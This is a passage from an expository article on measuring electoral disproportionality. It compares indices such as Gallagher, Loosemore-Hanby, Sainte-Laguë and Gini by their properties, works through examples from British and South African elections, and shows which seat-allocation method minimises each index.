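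Ordering claimants by size of claim would be a mistake in a Lorenz curve for voters, but it is deliberate here because it gives the index a sign. A negative value means that, on balance, the division favours small claimants, and a positive value means that it favours large ones. The index always lies between −1 and 1 and can come close to either end. If 99 creditors claim 1 euro each, another claims 9,801 euros and the estate is 50 cents, equal awards give 99 per cent of the money to creditors with 1 per cent of the claims. The index is then −0.98.

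The same formula works for seats if parties with more votes never have fewer seats. It gives +0.224 for 4-1-0, which favours the largest party, and −0.032 for 3-1-1, which slightly favours the smallest. Results that favour small parties seem to be rare in practice. Using their own signed measure, Hanretty and McMenamin (2026) found in *Who does disproportionality favour?* that disproportionality favoured small parties in about 4 per cent of elections.

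The drawback of a signed index is that gains and losses can cancel. Suppose the claims are 1, 4 and 5 and the estate is 4. The *random arrival* rule pays creditors in full, one at a time, until the money runs out, and averages the results over all orders of arrival. The awards are 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83, compared with 0.4, 1.6 and 2 under proportional division. They are also the Shapley values of a game in which a group of creditors is worth whatever remains after everyone else has taken their full claim. The middle creditor gains at the expense of the other two, so the curve crosses the diagonal.

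Mirás Calvo and colleagues therefore define a second index, which counts the areas above and below the diagonal as positive. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is zero only for proportional division. Here the signed index is −0.029 and the unsigned one is 0.036. Whenever the two differ in size, the curve crosses the diagonal. The unsigned index can still understate the inequality, since the ordinary Gini index, which orders creditors by the fraction of their claim they recover, is 0.063.

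They compare ten rules. Equal awards always has the lowest signed index and equal losses the highest among rules under which a creditor with a larger claim never receives less or loses less than one with a smaller claim. Their new result concerns the *average of awards* rule, which averages all permitted divisions. In the Lorenz order, it falls between two older rules: Piniles' rule, which favors small claimants at least as much, and the minimal overlap rule, which favors them at most as much. It has no general ranking against the proportional, Talmud or random arrival rules, because which rule favors small claimants more depends on the size of the estate. When the estate is exactly half the total claims, as in the example with four creditors, seven of the ten rules give the proportional division.

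The index for awards can be close to zero even when the losses are very unequal. If the estate in that example is 16 million instead of 9, equal awards pay 3, 4, 4.5 and 4.5 million, and the index is only −0.064. But the losses are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.5 million, so the two largest creditors bear all of them, and the same index applied to the losses is +0.51. Mirás Calvo and colleagues prove that the estate times the index for awards, plus the total loss times the index for losses, always equals zero. The closer the creditors are to full payment, the less one can tell from the index for awards who bears the shortfall.

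Proportional division is itself open to dispute. Mirás Calvo and colleagues give an example with claims of 1, 1 and 38 and an estate of 2. Proportional division pays 0.05, 0.05 and 1.9, while six of the other rules, including random arrival, pay 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The index for these six is −0.45, which looks like a large deviation, but it becomes zero if we cap the third claim at 2, the most that creditor could receive. The claims are then 1, 1 and 2, and the six rules pay exactly in proportion to them.

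## Testing and choosing an index

By 2003 political scientists had so many indices that they needed a way to choose between them. Taagepera and Grofman judged 19 indices by 12 criteria in *Mapping the Indices of Seats–Votes Disproportionality and Inter-Election Volatility*. Some came from research on volatility, which compares parties' shares at one election with their shares at the next. The same formulas can measure disproportionality and volatility because both involve comparing two lists of shares.

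Karpov's *Measurement of disproportionality in proportional representation systems* (2008) and Koppel and Diskin's *Measuring disproportionality, volatility and malapportionment* (2009) listed properties that a good index should have and checked which formulas have them. They call this an axiomatic approach.

### Zero, scale and upper limit

One uncontroversial property is *anonymity*, which means that the parties' names make no difference. If two parties exchange both their votes and their seats, the index should stay the same. All the main indices have this property.

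An index should also reach its minimum only under exact proportionality. The main indices pass this test too, unless they exclude parties below a cut-off. Suppose one party wins 20 per cent of the seats with 4.9 per cent of the votes, and the others divide the rest in proportion to their votes. Each of the others has an advantage ratio of 80/95.1, or 0.84. The D'Hondt index with a 5 per cent cut-off excludes the first party, so it is 0.84, which is lower than its value of 1 for a perfectly proportional result.

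Since seats are indivisible, an index that is zero only under exact proportionality is rarely zero. Arredondo, Martínez-Panero and colleagues (2020), in *New indexes for measuring electoral disproportionality*, prefer indices that count only the seats misplaced beyond the unavoidable rounding. Each index uses the result of one apportionment method as its benchmark. In the five-seat example with votes of 60, 28 and 12 per cent, a Sainte-Laguë benchmark gives 3-1-1 a score of zero, and a D'Hondt benchmark gives 4-1-0 a score of zero. These indices are useful if a country has already chosen a method, but they can't help it choose one.

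*Scale invariance* means that only shares matter, so 400 seats out of 600 count the same as 4 out of 6. Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot (2018), in *A characterization of two disproportionality and malapportionment indices*, doubt that this is always right. Suppose two parties have half the votes each. With six seats, a 4-2 split is one seat away from exact proportionality. With 600 seats, a 400-200 split is 100 seats away, which looks much more serious. With three seats, a 2-1 split is as close to proportional as possible. The seat shares are the same in all three cases, so every index based on shares gives them the same score.

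Pearson's chi-squared, which is the Sainte-Laguë index multiplied by the number of seats, does separate the three cases, with values of 0.67, 66.7 and 0.33. But it would make large parliaments look worse than small ones whose shares are equally far off. Scale invariance seems the smaller drawback when comparing countries.

The Gallagher index runs from 0 to 100 in theory, but *An Upper Bound on the District-Level Disproportionality* (2025) points out that a free and fair election cannot reach 100. For example, when there is only one seat, the winner must have at least as many votes as any other party. If the winner's vote share is v, the sum of the other parties' squared shares is therefore at most v(1 − v), and the index is at most √((1 − v)/2), which is always below 70.7 per cent. If 50 parties each get 2 per cent of the vote and one of them takes the seat, the Gallagher index is 70 and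 the Loosemore-Hanby index is 98.

Gallagher index values for real elections are usually far below the maximum of 100. In Barbados one party won all 30 seats in both 2018 and 2022, yet Trinity College Dublin's dataset puts the index at only 24.9 and 28.9. Reading 25 as "a quarter of the way to the worst case" would badly understate how disproportional such a result is.

### Splits and newcomers

Suppose party A has 60 per cent of the votes and 64 per cent of the seats, and party B has the rest. A then splits into two parties, each with 30 per cent of the votes and 32 per cent of the seats. Every voter is as well represented as before, so one might expect the index to stay the same.

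| Index | Before the split | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loosemore-Hanby | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Sainte-Laguë | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gini | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| D'Hondt | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Gallagher | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Rae | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Angle between votes and seats | 4.3° | 4.8° |

The Gallagher and Rae indices fall, while the angle rises. The Lijphart index, which is the largest single gap, stays at 4 because B's gap is also 4 points. It would drop to 2 if B split in half as well.

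Whether this is a fault depends on what one is measuring. Gallagher wanted many small gaps to score lower than a few large ones, and any index that does so will be affected by splits.

A related test adds a party that wins votes but no seats. Its presence should not change which of two seat allocations among the other parties is more proportional. In the earlier two-seat example, adding a third party with 10 votes reversed the ranking on the Loosemore-Hanby index but not on the Sainte-Laguë index. Gallagher called the Sainte-Laguë index "probably the soundest" in theory.

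His own index fails the test. Before the newcomer arrives, giving both seats to the largest party scores 24.4 and giving one to each party scores 25.6. Afterwards the scores are 28.4 and 24.6, so their order reverses. The Gini index passes because a newcomer with a share w of the votes changes it from G to (1 − w)G + w, which keeps the allocations in the same order.

### The principle of transfers

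In 1920 the economist Hugh Dalton proposed a test for measures of income inequality. If a richer person gives money to a poorer one without becoming the poorer of the two, measured inequality should fall. To apply this test to seats, we have to decide which of two parties is richer. Taagepera and Grofman found that this can be ambiguous, because one party may have more excess seats while the other has a larger excess for its size.

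Suppose A has 55 per cent of the seats on 50 per cent of the votes, and B has 4 per cent of the seats on 2 per cent of the votes. A looks more over-represented if we compare surpluses, which are 5 points for A and 2 for B, but B looks more over-represented if we compare ratios, since it has twice its proportional share and A has only 1.1 times its own. Moving one point of seat share from A to B lowers the sum of the squared gaps between their seat and vote shares from 25 + 4 = 29 to 16 + 9 = 25, but raises the sum of their terms in the Sainte-Laguë index from 25/50 + 4/2 = 2.5 to 16/50 + 9/2 = 4.82.

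If a single party C has the other 48 per cent of the votes and 41 per cent of the seats, the full indices are:

| Index | Before | After one point moves from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Gallagher | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Angle | 7.3° | 7.1° |
| Loosemore-Hanby | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Lijphart | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Gini | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Sainte-Laguë | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| D'Hondt | 2.0 | 2.5 |

When a small share t moves from party i to party j, the sum of squared gaps in the Gallagher index changes by about 2t × (j's gap − i's gap), and the Sainte-Laguë index changes by about 2t × (j's advantage ratio − i's advantage ratio). So the Gallagher index falls when seats go to the party with the smaller surplus, the Sainte-Laguë index falls when they go to the party with the lower ratio, and each satisfies Dalton's principle in its own sense.

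The two senses can conflict only if both parties are over-represented or both are under-represented. When one party has more than its share and the other has less, the first has both the larger gap and the higher ratio, and nearly every index improves after a transfer from the first to the second. The Loosemore-Hanby index stays the same in exactly the cases where the two senses can conflict. This is a mild failure of Dalton's principle because the index should sometimes fall in those cases, but it never moves in the wrong direction.

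A 2019 article by Goldenberg and Fisher examines whether the Sainte-Laguë index satisfies the principle. The index therefore fails if the unit is the party, as the example shows, but passes if the unit is the voter. B's voters already have twice the average representation and A's have 1.1 times, so moving seats from A to B transfers representation from less privileged voters to more privileged ones. Dalton was writing about people, so the reading by voters seems closer to his original idea. Someone interested in the balance between parties in parliament can still reasonably prefer to treat the party as the unit.

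Koppel and Diskin restated the principle formally to remove the ambiguity. They show that the cosine and a modified Gallagher index both have all the properties they list, and that the two rank results in the same order. One modification that would produce this order is to divide each list by the length of its arrow before applying Gallagher's formula. The formula then becomes √(1 − cos θ).

The cosine does not, however, satisfy the principle in its everyday form. Suppose four parties have 50, 2, 24 and 24 per cent of the votes, and 51, 1, 48 and 0 of 100 seats. Moving one seat from the first party to the second gives both exactly their share and leaves the other two unchanged. The Loosemore-Hanby index falls from 25 to 24, and the Gallagher and Sainte-Laguë indices also fall, but the angle rises from 29.0 to 29.3 degrees. Anyone relying on this result should check that Koppel and Diskin's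 version of the principle is the one that matters for their case.

The next table gives the results of the tests on which the indices differ. It leaves out the cut-offs that some authors add to the Rae and D'Hondt indices. In the last two columns, the transfer is too small to reverse the order of the two parties.

| Index | Range | Unchanged by a split | Ranking safe from a seatless newcomer | Seats move to a party with a smaller surplus | Seats move to a party with a lower ratio |
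|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosemore-Hanby | 0 to 100 | Yes | No | Never rises | Never rises |
| Rae | 0 to 200/n | No | No | Never rises | Never rises |
| Lijphart | 0 to 100 | No | No | Never rises | Can rise |
| Gallagher | 0 to 100 | No | No | Falls | Can rise |
| Sainte-Laguë | 0 to infinity | Yes | Yes | Can rise | Falls |
| D'Hondt | 1 to infinity | Yes | Yes | Can rise | Never rises |
| Gini | 0 to 100 | Yes | Yes | Can rise | Falls |
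| Angle | 0° to 90° | No | Yes | Can rise | Can rise |

No index can do best in every column, because the requirements for the two kinds of transfer conflict. The Gini index does best if the unit is the voter. If the unit is the party, the Gallagher index is the only one that always falls after a transfer, but it fails the tests for splits and newcomers. Taagepera and Grofman's narrow preference for Gallagher therefore depends on which criteria they included and how they weighted them.

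### Properties that single out one index

Bouyssou and colleagues approach the problem from the other end. Instead of scoring indices on a list of properties, they look for a few simple properties that only one index has. They find four for the Loosemore-Hanby index:

- Homogeneity, which is their name for scale invariance.
- Radial linearity: if every party's gap shrinks by half, so does the index.
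- Substitution: moving a seat between two over-represented parties, or between two under-represented ones, leaves the index the same as long as both stay on the same side.
- Invariance: if one seat moves away from a perfectly proportional result, the index rises by the same amount whatever the parties' entitlements were.

Any index with all four properties is the Loosemore-Hanby index, possibly multiplied by a constant. So anyone who dislikes that index has to reject at least one of those properties.

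Gallagher's index has every property on the list except substitution. Bouyssou and colleagues give an example of why one might drop that property. Four parties deserve 25 seats each, and the possible allocations are (0, 20, 25, 55) and (0, 20, 40, 40). They are equally bad for the first two parties, but the first allocation also treats the other two unequally. The Loosemore-Hanby index is 30 for both, while the Gallagher index is 27.8 for the first and 23.5 for the second. The Gallagher index is better if this difference seems important, but otherwise there is no reason to square the gaps.

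The Sainte-Laguë index also lacks invariance. Suppose a party that deserves 100 seats in a 300-seat parliament gets 99, and in another election a party that deserves one seat gets none. In each case one other party gets the extra seat. The Loosemore-Hanby index is 0.33 per cent both times, but the Sainte-Laguë index is 50 times as high in the second case, where the party's voters have lost all their representation.

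The Sainte-Laguë index also lacks radial linearity. Halving every gap divides the index by four, so a country with an index of 20 is not "twice as disproportional" as one with 10. Taking the square root before comparing values solves this problem.

Bouyssou and colleagues derive the Lijphart index in a similar way, but with a different form of substitution. Moving a seat between any two parties, even from an over-represented one to an under-represented one, leaves the index unchanged if the same third party has the largest gap before and after. With two or three parties, the Lijphart and Loosemore-Hanby indices are identical, because at most one party is over-represented or at most one is under-represented, and that party's gap equals the total gap on the other side. With four or more parties, the indices can differ. In the example above, the Lijphart index is 30 for the first allocation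 and 25 for the second.

They do not recommend either index. They think no single index is best, and that measuring malapportionment in a small country may call for a different index than in a large one. I think this is correct, but it does not address how often the choice of index would change a conclusion.

### How often the choice matters

Gallagher calculated six indices for 82 elections held in 23 countries between 1979 and 1989. The correlations between five of them were:

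| | Loosemore-Hanby | Rae | Sainte-Laguë | D'Hondt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Loosemore-Hanby | | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Rae | | | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Sainte-Laguë | | | | 0.50 |

The D'Hondt index differs most from the others, mainly because of tiny parties such as Italy's Val d'Aosta Union. The Gallagher and Loosemore-Hanby indices are nearly interchangeable here. Gallagher split three countries that had changed their electoral systems, giving 26 cases. Seven had the same rank on both indices, eleven differed by one place, and none differed by more than three.

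These correlations are high partly because the data include very different electoral systems. Britain, Canada and New Zealand used single-seat constituencies and show high disproportionality on any index, while West Germany and the Netherlands show low disproportionality. Across Gallagher's 26 country averages, the correlation between his index and the Sainte-Laguë index is 0.98. Among the 17 cases where his index is below 5, it drops to 0.82.

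At that end of the scale, the choice of index can reverse a comparison. Belgium averaged 3.9 on the Gallagher index, slightly better than Greece's 4.2 in the two elections of 1989. On the Sainte-Laguë index, Greece did better, scoring 3.2 to Belgium's 6.9.

Simulation results are less reassuring. In *Proporcionalita volebních formulí poměrných systémů*, a Czech study of apportionment methods, Lebeda (2006) generated 999 random elections with two to ten parties, giving each party a random number of votes up to 100,000. For each election, a program allocated the seats by ten methods in districts of 23 sizes, from 2 to 30 seats. Lebeda then applied eight indices to each of the 229,770 results (the article prints 299,770).

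The indices differed significantly and often contradicted one another. Lebeda focused on two, the Loosemore-Hanby index and one based on the most over-represented party, and proposed a weighted average of them as a compromise.

The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Gallagher compared countries, which differ greatly in how many seats each district has, and found that district size mattered more than the apportionment method. The seven most proportional cases on his index all had a higher tier, meaning seats allocated across larger areas to correct the district results. In the five-seat example the methods disagree about the last seat, but with ten seats D'Hondt, largest remainders and both versions of Sainte-Laguë would all produce 6-3-1. Lebeda kept the votes and district size fixed and changed only the method. The results then differ by a seat or so, and the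 ranking of the methods depends on how an index weighs that seat.

Ranking methods by an index can also be circular. Loosemore and Hanby concluded in 1971 that largest remainders was the most proportional method, but they measured proportionality with an index that largest remainders always minimises. Two years earlier, the political scientist Jean Blondel had ranked largest remainders last because it can favour small parties. Lebeda argues that a bias towards small parties is still disproportionality, and therefore ranks the methods separately by the amount of disproportionality and by its direction.

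### Britain's most disproportional election

Using the Loosemore-Hanby index, the Electoral Reform Society, a campaign group, declared the British election of 2015 the most disproportional in the country's history. A few weeks earlier, Renwick had used the Gallagher index and called the same election the least disproportional since 1992.

On the Loosemore-Hanby index, the 2015 election scored 24.0 and roughly tied with 1983 as the most disproportionate since 1945. It ranked eighth on the Gallagher index and first on the Sainte-Laguë index. In 1983 the main loser was the SDP–Liberal Alliance, which won 3.5 per cent of the seats with 25.4 per cent of the votes. The Gallagher index squares each party's gap, so this large gap of 21.9 points pushes it up. In 2015 the losses were spread over more parties, including the UK Independence Party, which won almost no seats.

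By all three indices, elections from 1950 to 1970 were fairly proportional. Disproportionality jumped in February 1974, when support for the two main parties began to break down, and by all three measures it remained high through 2015.

The election of July 2024 settled the argument about first place. Labour won 63.2 per cent of the seats with 33.7 per cent of the votes, while Reform UK won 0.8 per cent of the seats with 14.3 per cent of the votes. Labour's surplus alone was 29.5 points, and the Loosemore-Hanby index can't be lower than that. Calculated from the official results, the indices are approximately:

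| Election | Loosemore-Hanby | Gallagher | Sainte-Laguë |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 24 | 15 | 33 |
| 2024 | 30 | 24 | 50 |

The 2024 election ranks first on all three indices. The winner's very large seat surplus raises the Gallagher index, and the very low seat-to-vote ratios for Reform UK and the Greens raise the Sainte-Laguë index.

### Which property should decide

Researchers who are comparing many countries, or running a statistical study in which disproportionality is one of several variables, can choose an index for convenience, because the differences in the indices' properties hardly matter. The Gallagher index is the obvious choice, since Trinity College Dublin publishes its value for more than 1,450 elections in over 140 countries. If a study is limited to fairly proportional systems, however, it is worth repeating the analysis with the Sainte-Laguë index.

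An index of how equally an electoral system treats voters should be indifferent to splits and satisfy the transfer principle applied to voters. That leaves the Sainte-Laguë and Gini indices. The Sainte-Laguë index is easier to break down by party, and its square root measures the spread of voters' representation around the average. The Gini index is safer when some entitlements are close to zero, because one tiny party cannot make it arbitrarily large.

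Substitution should be the deciding criterion when someone wants to know how much went to the wrong participants. If an auditor finds that two partners were overpaid at the expense of a third, the amount to recover is the same however those two split the excess. The Loosemore-Hanby index gives that amount as a share of the total. A mediator worried about the worst grievance might prefer the Lijphart index, or the lowest advantage ratio if the participants differ greatly in size.

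An election's effect on government is harder to measure, and Renwick doubts that any single index can do it well. It would be more informative to report the largest party's surplus and whether that surplus gave it a majority.

No property gives a neutral way to rank apportionment methods on the same votes, because each of the main methods minimises a different index. The analyst has to defend the property first, and the choice of method then largely follows from it.

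## Choosing an allocation by minimising an index

One can also use a deviation index to divide the seats, by choosing the allocation with the lowest value. Three parties can share five seats in only 21 ways, so one could try them all. A parliament has far too many possible allocations for that, but for most of the common indices one can instead hand out the seats one at a time, giving each to the party whose next seat lowers the index most.

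### Which party gets the next seat

Suppose a party has a quota of q, based on the full number of seats, and holds x seats so far. The Gallagher index is lowest when the sum of (x − q)² over all parties is lowest, because the remaining steps in its formula do not change the order of the allocations. One more seat changes the party's term by

(x + 1 − q)² − (x − q)² = 1 − 2(q − x)

The seat should therefore go to the party furthest below its quota, the one with the largest q − x. In the five-seat example the quotas are 3.0, 1.4 and 0.6, so the seats go to A, A, B, A and C. A party at least a full seat below its quota always comes before one that is only a fraction below. Every party therefore first gets the whole-number part of its quota, and the remaining seats go to the parties with the largest fractions, which is the largest remainders method.

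The Sainte-Laguë index divides each party's term by its quota, so one more seat changes the term by

[1 − 2(q − x)] / q = (2x + 1)/q − 2

The −2 is the same for every party, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The best choice is the party with the lowest (2x + 1)/q, or equivalently the highest q/(2x + 1). The divisor is 1 for a party's first seat, 3 for its second and 5 for its third, which is the Sainte-Laguë sequence. *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* (2016) credits the proof to Sainte-Laguë (1910) and Owens (1921).

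For the equal proportions index, the quantity to minimise is the sum of v²/s, or q²/x in seats. Going from x to x + 1 seats lowers a party's term by

q²/x − q²/(x + 1) = q² / [x(x + 1)]

An extra seat reduces the index most when it goes to the party with the highest q/√(x(x + 1)), which is the quotient in the method of equal proportions. Because the index is the Sainte-Laguë index with votes and seats swapped, *The Census and the Second Law* (2017) describes equal proportions and the Sainte-Laguë method as duals. Sainte-Laguë also studied this version, according to *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* (2016), although the method is now named after Huntington.

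Giving each seat in turn to the party where it improves the index most never rules out a better combination later, because each further seat for the same party improves the index less than the one before. The best set of five seats is therefore the five that improve the index most. *Apportionment methods* (2015) proves this for any index that adds up one term with this property for each party. It also proves that an allocation minimises the index exactly when no transfer of a single seat between two parties would lower it, so a proposed allocation is easy to check. The proof does not cover the Gini index, which compares parties in pairs.

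### Absolute gaps and the highest ratio

Gallagher proved that largest remainders also minimises the Loosemore-Hanby index. Once every party has the whole part of its quota, each party that gets a leftover seat ends up above its quota, and each of the others falls short by the fractional part of its quota. Total surplus equals total shortfall, so the index, counted in seats, is the sum of the fractions that earned no seat. This sum is lowest when the leftover seats go to the largest fractions. In the five-seat example only B falls short, by 0.4 of a seat, so the index is 8 per cent.

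The proof covers only allocations that round each quota up or down, but no other allocation can do better. If one party is a full seat or more above its quota, another party must be below its own. Moving a seat from the first party to the second reduces the first party's gap by a full seat and adds less than a full seat to the second's. The same argument works in reverse for a party that is a full seat or more below its quota.

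The largest remainders method also minimises the largest single gap, the Lijphart index. Any other rounding gives a seat to a smaller fraction instead of a larger one, which increases the largest gap.

Minimising the D'Hondt index means keeping the highest ratio of seats to votes as low as possible. If a party with v votes and x seats wins one more seat, its ratio becomes proportional to (x + 1)/v. Each seat should therefore go to the party for which this is lowest, which is the party with the highest quotient v/(x + 1). Any other allocation gives some party a seat that it did not win under D'Hondt. The quotient for that seat was no higher than any winning quotient, so the party's ratio is at least as high as the highest ratio under D'Hondt.

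According to *Generalizations of Divisor Methods to Approval and Score Voting* (2017), the Sainte-Laguë method minimises the variance of representation across all voters, while D'Hondt only limits the representation of the best-represented voter. D'Hondt therefore does not minimise the Sainte-Laguë index, although both deal in ratios. In the five-seat example, D'Hondt's 4-1-0 has the highest index of the three allocations, 21.0 compared with 7.6 for 3-1-1.

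Gallagher corrected another claim, by Arend Lijphart and Robert Gibberd, that D'Hondt minimises the sum of the parties' next quotients, meaning each party's largest quotient that has not yet won a seat. Suppose A has 60 votes and B has 28, and A has taken the first seat. If B takes the second, the next quotients are 30 for A and 14 for B, a sum of 44. If A takes it, they are 20 and 28, a sum of 48. D'Hondt gives the second seat to A, because 30 is more than 28, even though this makes the sum higher.

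Gallagher concluded that no sum of error terms could produce a D'Hondt index. Strictly speaking, one can, because a result by Balinski and Ramírez, reported in *Apportionment methods*, implies that D'Hondt minimises the sum of (x − q + ½)²/q. But this formula measures each party's distance from a point half a seat below its quota, so it is not zero under exact proportionality, and Gallagher was right that it would not make a sensible index.

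| Index to minimise | The next seat goes to the party with the highest | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Loosemore-Hanby, Gallagher or Lijphart | q − x | Largest remainders |
| Sainte-Laguë | v/(2x + 1) | Sainte-Laguë |
| Equal proportions | v/√(x(x + 1)) | Equal proportions |
| D'Hondt | v/(x + 1) | D'Hondt |

A method that minimises one index may not minimise another with a slightly different formula. The Webster method (Webster is the American name for Sainte-Laguë) does not always minimise Kestelman's "Webster index", the sum of |1 − s/v| over all parties, although Kestelman says it does. Suppose there are nine seats and the quotas are 7.3, 0.46, 0.44, 0.4 and 0.4. The Webster method gives eight seats to the largest party and one to the second, for an index of 4.27. Giving all nine to the largest party lowers the index to 4.23, though few people would call that allocation fairer.

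### Every method wins on its own index

The province of Free State in South Africa elected 30 members to its legislature in 2004. The four largest parties had 82.1, 8.9, 2.1 and 1.3 per cent of the votes, and 17 others shared the remaining 5.7 per cent. Van Eck, Visagie and de Kock (2005), in *Fairness of seat allocation methods in proportional representation*, worked out the seats under several methods. The index values below follow from their figures:

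| Method | Seats of the four largest parties | Loosemore-Hanby | Sainte-Laguë | D'Hondt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest remainders | 25-3-1-1 | 5.7 | 9.7 | 2.53 |
| Sainte-Laguë | 26-3-1-0 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 1.61 |
| D'Hondt | 27-3-0-0 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 1.13 |

Each method has the lowest value on its own index, so choosing the index decides first place before anyone counts a vote.

Van Eck and colleagues compared the methods by the sum of the absolute gaps between vote shares and seat shares, which is twice the Loosemore-Hanby index. They used 20 sets of votes, one national and nine provincial from each of South Africa's 1999 and 2004 elections. Over all 20, the gaps totalled 139 points under largest remainders, 173 under Sainte-Laguë and 275 under D'Hondt. The total was 155 under South Africa's own method, a version of largest remainders that divides the votes by one more than the number of seats.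 This lowers the quota of votes per seat and tends to help large parties.

They concluded that ordinary largest remainders was the fairest method for South Africa, and noted that other measures, such as the Rae and Gallagher indices, gave similar results. But largest remainders also minimises those indices (the Rae index only if no party falls below that index's cut-off), so their results are not independent support. The size of the differences is more informative than the order, because nothing guaranteed that D'Hondt would do twice as badly.

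The study also used a computer to search for the best allocation by *integer programming*, which minimises a formula whose unknowns must be whole numbers. The first of three programs minimised the largest gap. The second minimised the sum of the gaps. It used two variables for each party, one for a surplus and one for a shortfall, because this kind of program cannot handle absolute values directly. The third minimised a weighted sum of the squares of these variables, so that neither could become very large.

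All three programs gave the same seats as largest remainders in all 20 cases. This was certain to happen, because largest remainders minimises both the largest gap and the sum of the gaps, and therefore any weighted combination of them. Integer programming is more useful when there are extra conditions that the standard methods were not designed for, such as a minimum number of seats for a region or a maximum for a party, because each condition can be added to the program as a constraint.

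Bolun (2019), in *Characterization of Some Apportionment Methods*, lists a dozen indices and reports that each, except one by Burt Monroe, is minimised by largest remainders, Sainte-Laguë or D'Hondt. Kestelman points out that largest remainders minimises Monroe's index too, because the index divides the sum of squared gaps by a number that depends only on the votes. The Congressional Research Service, in *The House of Representatives Apportionment Formula* (2013), similarly reports that each method under discussion in the United States is the most equitable by at least one test.

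*Dynamic adjustment* (2013), a Swedish proposal for electoral reform, uses the Sainte-Laguë index as one of its two measures because Sweden already allocates seats by a form of the Sainte-Laguë method. This choice is sensible for measuring how far districts and thresholds move the result away from a principle the country has adopted, but it would not help in deciding whether to adopt a different principle.

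### How a new party can move a seat

Choosing an allocation by minimising an index can carry the index's paradoxes into the allocation. In Gallagher's two-seat election, largest remainders gives 2-0 when the votes are 68 and 22, but 1-1-0 once a third party wins 10 new votes. Before the third party enters, the larger party is 0.51 of a seat below its quota after taking its first seat and the smaller party is 0.49 below, so the larger party also gets the second seat. The new votes cut both quotas by a tenth, which is a bigger amount for the larger party. The shortfalls become 0.36 and 0.44, so the second seat goes to the smaller party. Political scientists call this the *new-state paradox*, after the American states for which it first mattered.

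Sainte-Laguë, like every divisor method, compares two parties' claims to a seat in the same way whether or not a third party runs. For the second seat, it compares 68/3, or about 22.7, with 22.

Gallagher warned that one could use the Loosemore-Hanby index to "prove" that largest remainders was more proportional than Sainte-Laguë in the second election. The two methods allocate seats differently there only because largest remainders is subject to the paradox.

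Enlarging the parliament can cause a similar problem. Kestelman recounts that after the 1880 US census, officials found Alabama would get eight seats in a House of 299 but only seven in a House of 300. An extra seat raises every quota by the same percentage, so it adds more to the fractions of large states than to those of small ones. A small state can then lose a leftover seat to a larger one.

Unlike divisor methods, the largest remainders method guarantees that every party gets its quota rounded up or down. Michel Balinski and Peyton Young proved that, with four or more parties, no method with this guarantee can avoid both the Alabama paradox and the *population paradox*, in which a fast-growing state loses a seat to a slower-growing one.

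Bolun estimated how often methods that give up the guarantee violate it, by simulating a million random elections for each combination of numbers of parties and seats. With five parties and 101 seats, the Sainte-Laguë method gave some party more than its quota rounded up or less than its quota rounded down in 0.08 per cent of elections. The figure was 0.3 per cent for equal proportions and 8 per cent for D'Hondt. For Sainte-Laguë, this seems a very small drawback compared with the benefit of avoiding the paradoxes, though real votes are not random and the rates in practice may differ.

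### When several allocations share the lowest value

The D'Hondt index depends only on the party with the highest ratio, and the Lijphart index only on the party with the largest gap. Even so, with whole seats and no extra conditions, only one allocation minimises each index unless two parties tie for a seat. Under D'Hondt, every other allocation gives some party a seat with a losing quotient, which always raises the highest ratio when there are no ties.

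This changes if every party is guaranteed a seat. Suppose three parties have 60, 39 and 1 per cent of the votes and there are ten seats. With one seat, the smallest party has 10 per cent of the seats for 1 per cent of the votes, a ratio of 10. Neither large party can have a ratio above about 2, however the other nine seats are split. All eight ways of splitting them, from 1-8-1 to 8-1-1, therefore have a D'Hondt index of 10. Minimising the index could thus give eight seats to the party with 39 per cent of the votes and one to the party with 60 per cent.

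The usual fix is to minimise the highest ratio first, then the second highest among the allocations that remain, and so on. This order of comparison is called "leximax". The second-highest ratio is lowest under 6-3-1, at 1.00, compared with 1.03 under 5-4-1, so this method chooses 6-3-1. D'Hondt gives the same result if each party starts with one seat and the divisors continue from there. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) describes leximax-Phragmén, a rule that extends D'Hondt to ballots on which voters approve several candidates.

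The largest gap can fail in the same way. Suppose four parties win 45, 35, 19 and 1 per cent of the vote and share ten seats, with at least one seat guaranteed to each. The smallest party's seat share is then always at least 9 points above its vote share. The allocations 4-3-2-1, 5-3-1-1 and 4-4-1-1 all have a largest gap of 9 points. The next-largest gap is 5 points in the first and 9 in the other two, so the repair selects 4-3-2-1.

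The repair still leaves a choice between starting from the highest ratio and starting from the lowest. Suppose the aim is instead to make the lowest ratio as high as possible. For the parties with 60, 39 and 1 per cent, the lowest ratio is 0.77 under 6-3-1 and 0.83 under 5-4-1, so 5-4-1 is now better. *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* notes that Sainte-Laguë also considered this aim, and that it leads to a method named after John Quincy Adams, which gives every party one seat and then distributes the rest by D'Hondt, ignoring those first seats.

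Indices that add up a term for every party rarely have this problem with seats, because the other parties' terms still count when one party's term is fixed. Here the Loosemore-Hanby index selects 6-3-1 and the Sainte-Laguë index 5-4-1. (With rewards that can take any value, ties are harder to avoid.)

### Subtracting the unavoidable part

If some deviation is unavoidable, one can compare the result with the best attainable allocation instead of with exact proportionality. Arredondo and colleagues find this allocation by applying an allocation method to the national votes, as though the country were one constituency without thresholds. They use national votes because a comparison within each constituency would not count the deviation that first-past-the-post causes. They then count how many seats would have to change parties to turn the actual parliament into this allocation, and divide by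 the total number of seats.

In Germany's 2013 election, nearly 16 per cent of the votes went to parties that won no seats. With D'Hondt as the benchmark, those parties would have had 94 of the 631 seats, so the avoidable deviation is 14.9 per cent. With Sainte-Laguë, they would have had 96 seats, so the avoidable deviation is 15.2 per cent. The Loosemore-Hanby index is 15.7.

Arredondo and colleagues calculated these figures for 55 elections in five countries. The averages, in per cent, were:

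| Country | Elections | D'Hondt benchmark | Sainte-Laguë benchmark | Loosemore-Hanby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 5 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Germany | 12 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
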